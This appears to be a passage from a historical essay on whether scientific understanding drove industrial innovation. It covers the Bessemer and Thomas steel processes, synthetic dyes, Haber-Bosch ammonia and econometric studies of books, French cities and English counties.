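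Josiah Heath had already patented the use of 1 to 3 percent of a manganese compound in crucible steel in 1839, and the price of good steel in Sheffield fell by 30 to 40 percent. Bishop doubts whether Heath understood the compound's chemical effect, and counts at least five men besides Mushet who patented manganese for steelmaking in 1856. Mushet's explanation was that manganese takes up the oxygen, but he wrote that he did not "profess to be an iron chemist" and based his authority on the number of his experiments. His patents lapsed in 1859 because nobody paid the renewal fee.

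For about ten years Mushet claimed in the engineering press that he had rescued the process, while Bessemer, Bishop notes, stayed out of the early debate. In 1857 William Green, a correspondent of the *Mining Journal*, wrote that phosphorus was Bessemer's chief difficulty and that the evil Mushet proposed to cure was "more visionary than real". The *Mining Journal* itself held that year that the quality of malleable iron depended more on mechanical than on chemical processes. Bessemer later wrote that he had made good steel with no manganese at all. That was true of his Swedish iron, but most British works needed both manganese and a remedy for phosphorus. Either one alone could still leave metal that broke, so a works that tried them separately might reasonably have given up on both.

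### A converter lined with lime

Bessemer steel made with low-phosphorus ore and manganese spread quickly, but most of the ore in Britain, France, Germany and Belgium contained too much phosphorus. By the early 1870s the price of hematite iron had doubled and speculators were rushing to buy ore land in Spain. Bell estimated that iron from Cleveland, in north-east England, was worth at least £4 million less than the same amount of hematite iron, chiefly because of phosphorus. He also warned that separating phosphorus from iron might defeat "our most scientific men".

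Sidney Gilchrist Thomas was a clerk at a London police court who studied chemistry in the evenings. Around 1870 he heard a lecturer say that whoever removed phosphorus in the Bessemer converter would make his fortune. By the end of 1875 he had concluded that the lining was to blame. Phosphorus formed an acid, the lining was acid, and the two would not combine. A lining of lime or magnesia, which are bases, would let the phosphorus stay in the slag:

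$$\mathrm{2P + 5FeO + 3CaO \rightarrow Ca_3(PO_4)_2 + 5Fe}$$

The iron oxide comes from the blast, which burns some of the iron. Molten iron cannot remove the oxygen from calcium phosphate at the converter's temperature, so the phosphorus does not return to the metal. Each kilogram of phosphorus needs at least 2.7 kilograms of lime, and each kilogram of silicon uses up about 4 more. The lining cannot supply that much for long, so the operator must also add lime to the converter.

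Metallurgists already knew that a slag rich in lime removes phosphorus, according to a 2019 history of converter steelmaking published by Taylor & Francis, but such a slag quickly destroyed an acid lining. The blow also had to last longer, because carbon takes most of the oxygen while it remains in the iron. The phosphorus burns mainly after the flame drops, which is when a Bessemer operator would stop. A steelmaker therefore had to change the lining, the slag and the length of the blow together. A sensible tinkerer would change one at a time, but that gave a ruined lining or steel that still had its phosphorus. Bessemer may have been doing this when he tried his long series of failed fluxes, since any basic flux would have reacted with the silica lining.

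Thomas first tried to build a converter in his fireplace at home, but could not get enough blast. His cousin Percy Gilchrist, a chemist at Welsh ironworks, took over the experiments, and Edward Martin, the manager at Blaenavon, gave them room to work at the same works whose iron had misled Bessemer. According to the *Biographical Notice of Sidney Gilchrist Thomas*, they treated batches of between 6 pounds and half a ton, and Gilchrist made about a hundred analyses, which showed that they had removed between 20 and 99.9 percent of the phosphorus. The idea was evidently right, but they could not yet get consistent results.

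Thomas announced this at a meeting of the Iron and Steel Institute in March 1878, to little effect. *Sidney Gilchrist Thomas (1850-1885), metallurgist and inventor*, from Grace's Guide, reports that he and Gilchrist wrote a full paper for the autumn meeting, but the institute did not hear it until May 1879. A five-ton trial with William Menelaus, the manager at Dowlais, was discouraging. Edward Windsor Richards, who managed a large works in Cleveland, then took up the process and proved it there in 1879.

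Steelmakers could now use the phosphoric ores of Cleveland, Lorraine, Luxembourg and much of Germany and Belgium, and they sold the slag to farmers as fertilizer. The new process even needed phosphorus, which replaces silicon as the main source of heat in a lime-lined converter. According to Kiel University, the pig iron must contain 1.5 to 2 percent phosphorus or the converter "blows cold". Some iron therefore had too much phosphorus for Bessemer's converter and too little for Thomas's, and neither man could have guessed this from the success of his own converter.

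### How much theory the repair needed

Bessemer's own solution, choosing ore low in phosphorus, needed hardly any theory. A steelmaker needed to know only that pig iron with more than about a tenth of a percent of phosphorus would fail, not why. Mokyr counts measured regularities like this one as part of the epistemic base. But thinking to look for phosphorus, and measuring such small amounts of it, required the skill of trained chemists, which even a puddler with forty years' experience lacked.

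Thomas needed a more general idea, that acids combine with bases, which was elementary enough to be in every chemistry textbook. From it he worked out which part of the converter to change, without any theory of how heat and concentration determine which reactions occur. Bessemer had far more money and equipment, but he had spent his time on what went into the metal.

But the lack of this idea cannot explain the whole delay. George Snelus, another British metallurgist, patented a lime lining in 1872, before Thomas, but did not develop it into a working industrial process. Many experts blamed the converter's great heat rather than its lining. They were partly right, but this led them to look for cooler processes. Bessemer's success with hematite had also made the problem less urgent until that ore became expensive.

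The lining was also hard to make. Ordinary burnt lime crumbles when it takes up moisture from the air, and the bricks had to survive violently boiling metal. Steelmakers eventually used magnesian limestone, burned very hard and bound with tar. Thomas had his explanation by the end of 1875, but he and his partners needed more than three years of furnace trials before a large works could apply it.

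## Synthetic dyes and ammonia: what theory shortened and what it did not

Thomas got the idea for his lime lining from ordinary textbook chemistry. More than a century earlier, William Cullen had promised manufacturers this kind of help but could not deliver it. Mokyr quotes the historian Jan Golinski, who called the promise "more in the nature of a promissory note than a cashed-in achievement", and dates the full flurry of new chemical techniques to the mid-nineteenth century. Dyes are a good test of whether better understanding caused that flurry, because the theory that dye-makers lacked can be clearly dated to 1865, nine years after the first commercially successful synthetic dye.

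### Mauve and its relatives

In 1856 William Perkin, an eighteen-year-old chemistry student in London, tried to make quinine, the standard drug for malaria. Chemists knew how many atoms of each element a quinine molecule contains, but not how the atoms fit together. Perkin noticed that two molecules of allyltoluidine, which he could make from coal-tar chemicals, would add up to quinine if he put in some oxygen and took out some water:

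$$\mathrm{2\,C_{10}H_{13}N + 3\,O \rightarrow C_{20}H_{24}N_2O_2 + H_2O}$$

The sum is right, but the experiment produced a reddish-brown sludge. Molecules with the same atoms can be different substances, and the atoms in allyltoluidine are arranged so differently from those in quinine that adding oxygen could never have produced it. Chemists did not work out a route to quinine until 1944.

Perkin tried again with aniline, a simpler coal-tar compound, and got a black solid. Alcohol extracted a strong purple from the solid. The purple dyed silk, and Perkin sold it as mauve. His aniline was impure, and one of the impurities, toluidine, became part of the dye molecule.

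Perkin built on the work of other chemists, who had learned to make aniline from benzene with no thought of dyes. Johnson (2022), in *Making Ammonia*, quotes Perkin's comment that this was "a remarkable instance" of abstract research turning out to be useful. But nobody knew why aniline gave colours, so other inventors heated it with whatever chemicals they had. François-Emmanuel Verguin, a French chemist, got a bright red called magenta this way in about 1859, and blues, violets and greens followed within a few years.

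Like the steam engine, these dyes count against Mokyr's claim that poorly understood techniques stay isolated. Unlike canners, dye-makers could run a trial in hours with cheap ingredients, and anyone could see the result on a piece of silk. Any bright colour that survived washing would sell, so dye-makers did not need to find a particular molecule.

### What a structural formula adds

The German chemist August Kekulé proposed in 1865 that a benzene molecule is a ring of six carbon atoms, each bonded to a hydrogen atom. Aniline has the same ring, with a nitrogen-containing group in place of one hydrogen.

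Chemists could test this. All six places on the ring are alike, so replacing one hydrogen with bromine should always give the same substance. Replacing two should give three substances, because the second bromine can sit next to the first, one place further round, or opposite. Chemists could work out where the two bromines were by adding a third and counting the products. There would be two products if the first two bromines were neighbours, three if they were separated by one place, and one if they were opposite.

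A chemist who knows a molecule's structure can look for a cheap compound that already contains most of it and then list the bonds still to make. This matters most when the goal is a particular molecule, as it was for dye-makers trying to copy valuable plant dyes.

Alizarin, the red dye in madder root, was the first big success. Chemists had miscounted its atoms and thought it was related to naphthalene, a coal-tar compound with two rings, so they had tried to make it from that. In 1868 Carl Graebe and Carl Liebermann, who worked in Adolf Baeyer's laboratory in Berlin, heated natural alizarin with zinc dust, which strips out oxygen. They got anthracene, a coal-tar compound with three rings, and soon made alizarin from it. Knowing the right starting material was enough, even though they did not yet know where alizarin's two oxygen-hydrogen groups sat on the rings.

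Their method used bromine, which was too expensive for a factory. In 1869 Heinrich Caro of BASF, a chemical company in Ludwigshafen, and Perkin in London separately found that hot sulphuric acid could replace it. They applied for British patents one day apart. Structural theory was only partly responsible for synthetic alizarin, because Baeyer had discovered by experiment that zinc dust removes oxygen. But without some idea of molecular structure, chemists would have had little reason to care which compound remained.

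Theory also helped chemists design new colours. In 1876 Otto Witt, a chemist at a London dye works, compared two dyes with the same molecular skeleton. The yellow one had one nitrogen-hydrogen group attached and the brown one had three. He predicted that a dye with two would be orange, made it, and was right. These were azo dyes, which consist of two parts that a chemist can choose separately, so fifty compounds of one kind and fifty of the other give 2,500 possible dyes. A chemist could list them all in advance, but most would be worthless, and a dyer still had to test them on cloth.

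The dye industry grew enormously after 1865, partly because of Kekulé's work. Germany passed a national patent law in 1877, and companies such as BASF began to employ university-trained chemists in large numbers. Structural theory made those chemists much more useful, and patent protection helped give companies a reason to pay them.

### Seventeen years for indigo

Baeyer started work on indigo, the blue dye, in 1865. According to *Speed read*, a Nobel Prize summary of his work, he followed Kekulé's principle and inferred where the atoms were from how the compound reacted. He had a way to make indigo by 1880 and its structure by 1883. He was wrong about how the molecule's two halves face each other, but the mistake made no difference to anyone trying to manufacture the dye. X-ray studies corrected it in the 1920s.

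BASF secured the rights to Baeyer's process in 1880 and started selling "Little Indigo" in April 1881, according to Meile der Innovationen, a German site on the history of inventions. Dyers put the starting materials on the cloth, and the indigo formed in the fibre. The product was too expensive, and BASF stopped making it after three years. Another process failed after years of trials. BASF's *Who we are* reports that the company launched synthetic indigo in 1897, after 17 years of research and an investment of 18 million gold marks, more than its share capital.

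Indigo's structure helps explain what went wrong with Baeyer's process. The molecule has two identical halves, each with a nitrogen atom and a carbon atom attached to neighbouring positions on a benzene ring. Baeyer began with a ring that already had the carbon and then added the nitrogen, but much of the nitrogen went to the opposite side of the ring, where it was useless. The process also used toluene, and coal tar supplied far too little of it to replace the world's plant indigo.

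Karl Heumann, a chemist in Zurich, found two other routes. ChemistryViews' *Who Was the First to Synthesize This Molecule?* says that BASF abandoned the one starting from phenylglycine because of its low yields. The other started from anthranilic acid, which already has nitrogen and carbon attached at neighbouring places on its ring. BASF could make anthranilic acid from naphthalene, a plentiful waste product of coal tar. Naphthalene's two rings share a side, so breaking one open leaves two carbon atoms attached at neighbouring places on the other. The whole process took six reactions.

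| Starting material | Product | What BASF added |
|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | Phthalic acid | Strong sulphuric acid, with mercury |
| Phthalic acid | Anthranilic acid (two reactions) | Ammonia, then chlorine and caustic soda |
| Anthranilic acid | Phenylglycine-o-carboxylic acid | Chloroacetic acid |
| Phenylglycine-o-carboxylic acid | Indoxyl | Molten alkali |
| Indoxyl | Indigo | Air |

A chemist could work out most of this table on paper, but not the yields, and losses multiply over six reactions. If each reaction converts 90 percent of its material, 53 percent survives to the end, compared with only 12 percent if each converts 70 percent. BASF had to find the best temperature, concentration and equipment for every step, and make the acid and chlorine cheaply. Its chemist Rudolf Knietsch developed a better way to make strong sulphuric acid, partly for this purpose.

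According to BASF's company history, a thermometer broke during an experiment, and chemists noticed that the spilled mercury greatly improved the production of phthalic acid. They had no theory that could have led them to try mercury.

Theory was just as little help in choosing between Heumann's two routes. In theory both led to indigo, and BASF spent a fortune on the one that was easier to make work in the 1890s. In 1901 Johannes Pfleger, a chemist at the German company Degussa, added a compound called sodamide to the other, the low-yield phenylglycine process. This let the process run at a lower temperature, which destroyed less of the product. It became the better route, and manufacturers still use it.

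Ignorance explains only part of the 17-year delay, however. Baeyer could make real indigo in 1880, and customers might have paid his price if the dye had not also been available from plants. BASF had to outcompete an established farm product, a harder test than most of the techniques in earlier sections had to pass.

The work on indigo also led to other dyes. In 1901 René Bohn, a BASF chemist, applied the indigo recipe to a relative of alizarin, hoping to combine the advantages of both dyes. He got an unexpected molecule, indanthrene blue, which faded much less than indigo. BASF says dyes of this type increasingly replaced indigo. Bohn predicted the wrong result, but unlike Appert or Jenner he had a good reason to try the experiment.

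### Ammonia: how much to expect

The structure of ammonia is simple and its recipe fits on one line:

$$\mathrm{N_2 + 3H_2 \rightleftharpoons 2NH_3}$$

Air is mostly nitrogen, and farmers badly needed nitrogen fertilizer, much of which came from mineral deposits in Chile. Yet hardly anyone could get nitrogen to combine with hydrogen to form ammonia. Ekstrand (1920), in the *Award ceremony speech* for Fritz Haber's Nobel prize, mentions an 1884 attempt with iron filings that gave uncertain results. Around 1900 Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the founders of physical chemistry, thought he had succeeded using iron as a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Carl Bosch, then a young chemist at BASF, repeated the experiment and found that the ammonia came from nitrogen already in the iron.

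Nobody at the time knew how much ammonia to expect. The reaction runs in both directions and reaches a balance, or equilibrium, when ammonia breaks up as fast as it forms. A catalyst speeds up both directions equally, so it cannot change this balance. But chemists knew from general rules which way temperature and pressure would shift it. Making ammonia gives off heat, so a higher temperature shifts the balance towards nitrogen and hydrogen. The reaction also turns four volumes of gas into two, so a higher pressure shifts the balance towards ammonia.

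To put numbers on these rules, chemists used an equilibrium constant $K$, which is large when the balance favours ammonia. Roughly,

$$\ln K = -\frac{\Delta H}{RT} + C,$$

where $\Delta H$ is the heat of the reaction (negative when the reaction gives off heat), $R$ is a constant, $T$ is the absolute temperature and $C$ is an unknown number. Chemists could measure $\Delta H$, so they knew the shape of the curve but not its height. One good measurement of the balance at any temperature would fix $C$ and with it the whole curve. Haber, a chemist at Karlsruhe, could therefore measure at about 1,000 °C, where the reaction is fast, and calculate what would happen at 500 °C.

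In 1905 Haber and his assistant Gabriel van Oordt reported 0.012 percent ammonia at 1,023 °C and ordinary pressure. Walther Nernst, a physical chemist in Berlin, had just found a way to calculate $C$ from the heat properties of the pure substances, without running the reaction, and his result disagreed with Haber's. At a meeting in 1907 he called Haber's numbers very inaccurate. He was right that they were too high, since modern data give about 0.004 percent. At Nernst's urging, Haber measured again at higher pressure, where there would be more ammonia to measure. Nernst's calculation had helped expose a threefold error in $K$ at 1,000 °C that would have carried over to every other temperature.

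If the gases start in the right proportions and behave ideally, the share of ammonia $x$ at pressure $P$ (in atmospheres) follows from

$$\frac{x}{(1-x)^2} = 0.325\,K P.$$

Modern values of $K$, for making one molecule of ammonia, are about 0.067 at 300 °C, 0.0040 at 500 °C and 0.00014 at 1,000 °C. They give these upper limits:

| Temperature | 1 atmosphere | 100 atmospheres | 200 atmospheres |
|---|---|---|---|
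| 300 °C | 2% | 51% | 62% |
| 500 °C | 0.13% | 10% | 18% |
| 1,000 °C | 0.0045% | 0.45% | 0.9% |

The highest ammonia yield in the table is at 300 °C and 200 atmospheres. But an equilibrium calculation doesn't show how fast the reaction runs, and none of the catalysts worked fast enough at 300 °C. Haber therefore had to accept around 500 °C and use pressure to make up for the lower yield. In July 1909 he and Robert Le Rossignol showed BASF a small apparatus that made ammonia continuously, with osmium as the catalyst. At about 550 °C and 175 atmospheres, osmium could give 8 percent ammonia, compared with a maximum of about 11 percent according to the formula. Haber removed the ammonia by cooling and recirculated the remaining gas, so a low yield on each pass did not matter much.

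### Twenty thousand tests

The world's supply of osmium was only a few kilograms, according to Bosch (1932) in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*. Uranium also worked, but oxygen and water ruined it. Alwin Mittasch, a former student of Ostwald's, led BASF's search for a cheaper catalyst.

Bosch says his laboratory ran 24 small test reactors day and night for years and carried out 20,000 tests. Johnson turns this into more than 20,000 materials and mixtures, which is probably too many, because BASF also needed long tests to see whether a good catalyst would last. Johnson also says the laboratory could test 50 to 100 materials a week. At that rate, 20,000 tests would take about four to eight years.

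The most successful catalyst was iron with small amounts of aluminium and potassium oxides. Ostwald had tried iron, and Haber had tried it hundreds of times in pure form, since he and Mittasch had valued pure materials. In 1910 Haber wrote to BASF that iron "finally worked in an impure state". BASF applied for a patent on iron with additives by April 1910, less than a year after Haber's demonstration. So BASF had a good catalyst fairly early, and much of the later testing must have gone into improving it and looking for alternatives.

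Johnson is mostly right that the only way to find a catalyst was to make and test each possibility, but Mittasch did not choose his materials at random. According to a biographical entry, *Mittasch, Alwin*, he supposed that the metal briefly combines with nitrogen during the reaction. He knew from earlier work at BASF that certain stable oxides help metals combine with nitrogen, so he tried adding oxides. In his patent, Bosch suggested that the additives form a fine skeleton inside the iron and keep its surface from deteriorating. He later called this idea broadly correct, although he said the detailed explanation took many more years. Mittasch's team therefore started from a rough guess, but could learn only from tests which oxides to use and how much.

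The equilibrium calculation saved them far more work than that guess. If BASF had known nothing about the equilibrium and had repeated each of its 20,000 tests at every combination of five temperatures and five pressures, it would have needed 500,000 tests, or about 96 years at 100 a week. Without the calculation, chemists might also have rejected a perfect catalyst, because even that gives only 0.13 percent ammonia at 500 °C and ordinary pressure.

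Theory also gave BASF a reason to pay for the search. Johnson notes that Nernst's calculation assured the company that Haber's figures were correct. Managers could be confident that ammonia would form if Mittasch found a good enough catalyst, whereas an alchemist's patron could not have known whether any method would produce gold.

### The tubes that burst

Bosch put his first two production-size steel tubes in a reinforced concrete chamber, away from the rest of the works. They burst after 80 hours. He remarked that if he had filled them with osmium, the world's supply would have been lost.

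Bosch suspected that nitrogen had damaged the steel, because chemical books described a brittle compound of iron and nitrogen, but analysis found none. He had trained as a metallurgist and knew how to study the structure of steel under a microscope, a method chemical engineers rarely used at the time. He found that hydrogen had seeped into the hot steel and removed the carbon that made it strong. Later work showed that the carbon and hydrogen formed methane, which was trapped in the metal and cracked it.

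Bosch's team then tested other metals as a protective layer, but hydrogen either destroyed them or passed through. So Bosch stopped trying to keep all the hydrogen in. A reactor wall has to withstand the pressure and contain the gas, and he used a separate part for each. A thin lining of soft steel held nearly all the gas. Around it he put a strong steel jacket with small holes, which let the little hydrogen that got through the lining escape before it could damage the jacket. The lining still became brittle, but the jacket supported it. He had this reactor running in March 1911.

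Understanding and trial are hard to separate here. Bosch learned that he had a problem only when the tubes burst, since even experienced engineers had thought hydrogen harmless to steel. He needed the microscope to find the cause. Within months of finding it, he reached a solution that few people would have tried by chance, which was to drill holes in a vessel that has to withstand 200 atmospheres.

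BASF opened its first ammonia plant at Oppau in 1913, four years after Haber's demonstration, whereas indigo had taken seventeen years. Part of that speed came from what the company had learned from indigo and sulphuric acid. But theory also helped differently in the two cases. Baeyer's structure identified the right molecule and many possible routes to it, but not which of them would be profitable. Haber's equilibrium figures ruled out most temperatures and pressures before the expensive work began, though Mittasch and Bosch still had to find a catalyst and a reactor by experiment.

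Some of that experimentation was necessary only because chemists did not yet understand how gases react on metal surfaces. Gerhard Ertl worked out how ammonia forms on iron, step by step, in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2001 Claus Jacobsen and colleagues calculated that cobalt holds nitrogen too weakly and molybdenum too strongly, predicted that combining them would make a good catalyst, and confirmed it in the laboratory. Mittasch could not have made that calculation in 1910. Even so, most plants still use an iron catalyst much like his. BASF (2013) describes a newer reactor with a 15-centimetre wall of special steel that resists hydrogen without Bosch's perforated jacket. It still runs at more than 400 °C and 150 atmospheres, because chemists have not found a cheap catalyst that is fast enough at 300 °C.

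## Does the pattern hold beyond chosen cases?

Historians write about vaccination, steel and ammonia partly because each story has a moment when somebody worked out why the technique worked. Techniques without such a moment get less attention, so a pattern that appears in the famous cases might not hold for the rest. Economists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing thousands of books, almost two hundred French cities and every county in England. Their results support parts of Mokyr's argument, but they also lend support to the view that craft skill mattered more than knowledge of nature.

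### Two centuries of title pages

Mokyr's feedback loop is the easiest part of his theory to quantify. If growth in propositional knowledge makes work on techniques more productive, technical authors who drew on that knowledge should have written more influential works than those who did not. Koschnick, an economist at the University of Southern Denmark, tested this on 285,985 titles printed between 1600 and 1800, together with short descriptions of English patents from 1700 onwards. The titles are long enough to indicate what a book contains because English publishers of the time filled the title page with a summary, which averaged about 55 words.

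Koschnick sorted the titles by subject. He counted 6,266 as propositional (applied physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias) and 4,784 as prescriptive (technical works on trades and agriculture, navigation, scientific instruments and patents). The other subjects, from poetry to law, served as comparisons. He then used a language model to turn each title into a list of 768 numbers, so that titles about similar things have similar numbers. He used a model trained mostly on old texts because words have changed their meaning. In the eighteenth century, for example, a "fire engine" could be a steam engine.

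A title counts as innovative if later works in its field resemble it more than earlier ones did:

$$\text{innovation} = \frac{\text{similarity to later titles in the field}}{\text{similarity to earlier titles in the field}}$$

Koschnick compared each title with the 20 most similar earlier titles and the 20 most similar later ones, looking 20 years ahead. A book with a similarity of 0.66 to later titles and 0.60 to earlier ones would score 1.1, the ratio of the two. Works score high if they were new and had followers, whether or not they were right. One of the 20 highest-scoring titles in physics is an attack by Alexander Ross on the ideas of Sir Kenelm Digby, and Koschnick thinks it scores well because of Digby's influence.

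His other index estimates how much a title borrowed from the other kind of knowledge, which he calls the spillover it received:

$$\text{spillover} = \frac{\text{similarity of the title to recent titles of the other kind}}{\text{similarity of its predecessors to those same titles}}$$

A manual on pumps scores above one if it is closer to recent scientific writing than similar manuals from the previous twenty years were. The feedback loop then comes down to two elasticities, one for each direction:

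$$\beta = \frac{\partial \ln(\text{innovation})}{\partial \ln(\text{spillover})}$$

An elasticity of 0.1 means that titles with 1 percent more spillover were about 0.1 percent more innovative. The loop is positive when both elasticities are above zero. Koschnick estimated them for each twenty-year period, controlling for subject, year and title length.

| Period | Science and other propositional works → techniques | Techniques → propositional works |
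|---|---|---|
| 1640–1719 | Negative | About zero |
| 1720–1739 | Changing sign | About zero |
| 1740–1759 | 0.122 | 0.131 |
| 1760–1779 | 0.146 | 0.114 |

Before 1720, technical authors who borrowed from theory wrote less innovative works than those who did not. Koschnick found that many of the borrowers took traditional ideas from medicine or farming, and that others proposed things nobody could have used profitably, such as a burning glass for melting metal. This is further evidence that a false base can be worse than a narrow one, as it was for engineers who trusted Palmer's limit on the steam engine.

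For 1760 to 1779, a doubling of the spillover from propositional knowledge is associated with a 10.6 percent rise in innovation, and a doubling in the other direction with an 8.3 percent rise. But few authors can have differed nearly that much in the spillover they received. Fellows of the Royal Society received about 8.7 percent more spillover from propositional knowledge than other technical authors, and members of the Society of Arts, which gave prizes for useful inventions, received about 13.3 percent more. The fellows' advantage corresponds to a rise of only about 1.2 percent in the innovation index, given an elasticity of 0.146.

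It is hard to judge how much 1.2 percent matters. Among modern American patents, a 1 percent higher index is associated with 3.7 percent more citations by later patents. Among English patents from 1720 to 1799, it is associated with only 0.18 percent more, and the raw correlation is 0.02. The index therefore works much less well in the period that matters for Mokyr's thesis. It can still show the direction of a relationship across thousands of titles, but it is a poor measure of how much science contributed.

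### Could the result come from writing style?

Koschnick tested whether the pattern arose because all authors began to write in a more scientific style around 1740, with the better ones doing so first. He measured spillovers from subjects that should have had nothing to offer an engineer, including drama, poetry, prophecies and moral tales, and none showed the same rise. He then tried 45 comparison subjects, and for 1760 to 1779 none had as large an effect as the real pair in either direction. If the real pair were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 46 chance of ranking first, which gives a p-value of 0.022. For 1740 to 1759 one subject, medicine, had a larger effect on propositional works than the real pair did, but medicine is itself knowledge of nature.

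Koschnick also had a language model rewrite every title in a plain style, which replaced more than half the words. The positive results after 1740 mostly remained. One of the results for 1760 to 1779 is no longer statistically significant if patents count as a source of spillovers, but he left them out because few people could easily consult a patent.

Patents are closer to industrial practice than books. Koschnick found no relationship before 1760 between how innovative patents were and how much they drew on propositional knowledge. For 1760 to 1779, doubling this spillover was associated with a 9.4 percent rise in innovativeness, and the pattern was similar when he measured innovativeness by patent citations instead of his own index. The relationship was strongest in engines, metallurgy, mining, pottery, glass, food and ships. He found no significant relationship in textiles, the industry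 most people associate with the Industrial Revolution.

Koschnick stresses that these are associations. A gifted engineer might read widely and write influential books without the reading having caused the influence. His data cover only what people published or patented in England, so they miss secret methods and unwritten workshop knowledge. He left out the life sciences, so his results do not bear on Appert, Jenner or Lind.

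The dates are a bigger problem for the claim about whole economies. The innovation index needs twenty years of later titles, so it stops in 1780, about forty years before the improvements that, in Mokyr's account, kept the Industrial Revolution from stalling. A positive feedback loop can also be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose a 10 percent rise in one kind of knowledge causes a 1 percent rise in the other, which then adds 0.1 percent to the first. Each kind helps the other, but the effect soon dies out. Koschnick notes that his elasticities are not growth rates.

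The timing also fits Mokyr's theory a little too easily. Koschnick dates the change that should have started the loop from several events, from public lectures on Newton's science in the early 1700s to the founding in 1765 of the Lunar Society, a club of scientists and manufacturers. A change of sign at almost any point in between would have seemed to support the theory.

### Who bought the *Encyclopédie*

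Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, looked for the effect of knowledge by comparing places instead of books. Economists had usually measured education by literacy and found that it hardly mattered for early industrial growth. Mokyr had argued that the knowledge of a small minority mattered instead, so Squicciarini and Voigtländer needed a way to count that minority.

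Squicciarini and Voigtländer used sales of the *Encyclopédie*, the French reference work edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert. A cheaper edition of 1777 to 1779 cost 384 livres, about half a year's wages for a carpenter. One of its publishers secretly kept a list of 8,011 subscriptions, of which 7,081 were in 118 French cities. Lyon had 1,078, Paris had 487, and 22 towns had fewer than five each. Squicciarini and Voigtländer divided subscriptions by population and compared the result with the growth of almost 200 cities.

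Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster between 1750 and 1850, but the relationship was weaker before 1750. Soldiers from places with more subscribers were taller after 1820, which suggests that people there were better off, but they were not significantly taller before 1750. Literacy was higher in richer places but did not predict which places would grow.

A survey of more than 14,000 French firms from 1839 to 1847 shows more directly how knowledge may have helped. Squicciarini and Voigtländer used British patents to separate innovative industries from old ones. Firms were much more productive where many people had subscribed to the Encyclopédie, but only in the innovative industries.

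Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that places with many noble families, their proxy for wealth, grew faster only if they also had many subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*. This is evidence against the objection that these places grew because people who could afford the book could also afford to build factories. Total book sales did not predict growth. The subscriber list dates from the middle of the period of growth, so some cities may have attracted readers because they were already growing. But towns that had scientific societies before 1750 later had more subscribers, which suggests that people with similar interests lived there before the growth began.

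This is good evidence that an informed elite helped industry, but it does little to separate the effect of science from that of craft. The *Encyclopédie* described trades as well as theories. Sales of the *Descriptions des Arts et Métiers*, a collection of French manufacturing methods, followed nearly the same pattern across France and were also strongly associated with growth. A manufacturer might have gained more from a clear drawing of somebody else's machine than from any explanation of why it worked. In Mokyr's terms, the study is better evidence for the importance of low access costs than for that of wide epistemic bases. It is also mostly about adopting techniques, since France at first depended largely on British ones.

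### Watchmakers and low wages

Mokyr himself helped produce some of the best evidence for craft skill. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, asked why some of England's 41 counties industrialized while others lost the industry they had. They took the share of each county's men who worked in textiles in 1831. To estimate mechanical skill before the factories spread, they used the 1851 census to find men over 60 who worked as mechanics and toolmakers, most of whom had been apprentices in the 1790s.

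Mechanical skill, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explain 70 percent of the variation in textile employment. The elasticity is about 2 for skill and about −6 for wages, so a county with 10 percent more skilled men would have had a textile share about 21 percent larger, and one with 10 percent higher wages a share about 44 percent smaller. Literacy, local banks and nearby coal add almost nothing to the explanation. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), the published version of the study, has the same main finding.

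Mills may have attracted mechanics, rather than the other way around. To address this, Kelly and colleagues used the mid-eighteenth-century price of a watchmaking apprenticeship, which they expected to be low where skilled metalworkers were already common. The price predicted skill in the 1790s, and using it did not change the results. Skill and low wages did little to explain the location of shoemaking, food processing, clothing and woodwork, where methods were hardly changing. With only 41 counties, the exact elasticities are doubtful, but the pattern is clear enough.

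Other records fit the pattern. In 1799 the insurers of one textile mill valued its machinery ("clockmaker's work") at £950 and its power source ("millwright's work") at £350. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie complained that the cotton industry had taken so many of London's clockmakers and instrument makers that hardly any were left for ordinary jobs. In *The Wheels of Change*, Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek (2021) studied millwrights, the carpenters who specialized in water-powered machinery. They similarly argue that mechanical skill largely determined where industry was located on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr (2021) calls apprenticeship the main source of technical skill in this period.

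The county study does not show that science was unimportant, because literacy, banking and coal do not measure science. It also explains where in England the mills went, not why better machines kept appearing. But it fits well with Koschnick's result for patents. He found no significant benefit from propositional knowledge in textiles, where mechanical skill explains a great deal. The people who credit craftsmen seem to be mostly right about textiles, the largest industry of the early Industrial Revolution.

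### Wages, coal and the case against science

Robert Allen, an economic historian, explains the Industrial Revolution mainly by prices. Wages in eighteenth-century Britain were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour was worth inventing there and not elsewhere. Suppose a machine costs £20 and replaces one worker. It pays for itself in about ten months if the worker earns £25 a year, or twenty months if he earns £12. Allen's favourite example is the spinning jenny, which he says was "not rocket science". On his view, a French inventor who thought of the jenny would have had little reason to develop it, so the British did not need to know more than the French to develop it first.

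Kelly and colleagues found the reverse within England, where the new machines spread in the counties with low wages. Allen was comparing countries, so this does not refute him. An inventor may respond to high wages in the country as a whole, while the factory owner who buys his machine builds where labour is cheapest. Kelly and colleagues' comparison with France is more damaging to Allen's argument. They say that French labourers cost at least as much as English ones for the same amount of work, while highly skilled men were considerably cheaper in England. They also dispute that the machines were simple. A village carpenter could build a jenny, but later spinning machines required precisely made rollers, spindles and gears.

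They still give coal an indirect role. Early cotton mills used little steam, so nearby coal did not help them much, but cheap coal had supplied heat for forging and casting for centuries. In their account, this helped create the metalworkers the factories later needed.

Prices more easily explain why people wanted better techniques than why they managed to find them, as with Underwood's spoiled clams. But where trials are cheap and the parts are visible, as with much textile machinery, a strong reason to keep trying may be nearly enough.

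Another group of critics, in which Koschnick places Peter Mathias, Rupert Hall and Cormac Ó Gráda, argues that science before 1800 was too undeveloped to have had much direct effect on industry. Ó Gráda adds that cases such as the water wheel may not be typical, and that in textiles people mostly tweaked and tinkered. He does credit the spread of precise measurement. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2022) develop this theme in *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions*, where they argue for the role of practical mathematics.

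Koschnick's results partly reconcile the two sides. Technical works gained more from propositional knowledge if their titles were also close to the language of precise measurement. The elasticity was about 0.10 for a title of average closeness and about 0.13 for one a standard deviation closer. Industry may therefore have taken instruments and habits from science as much as theories.

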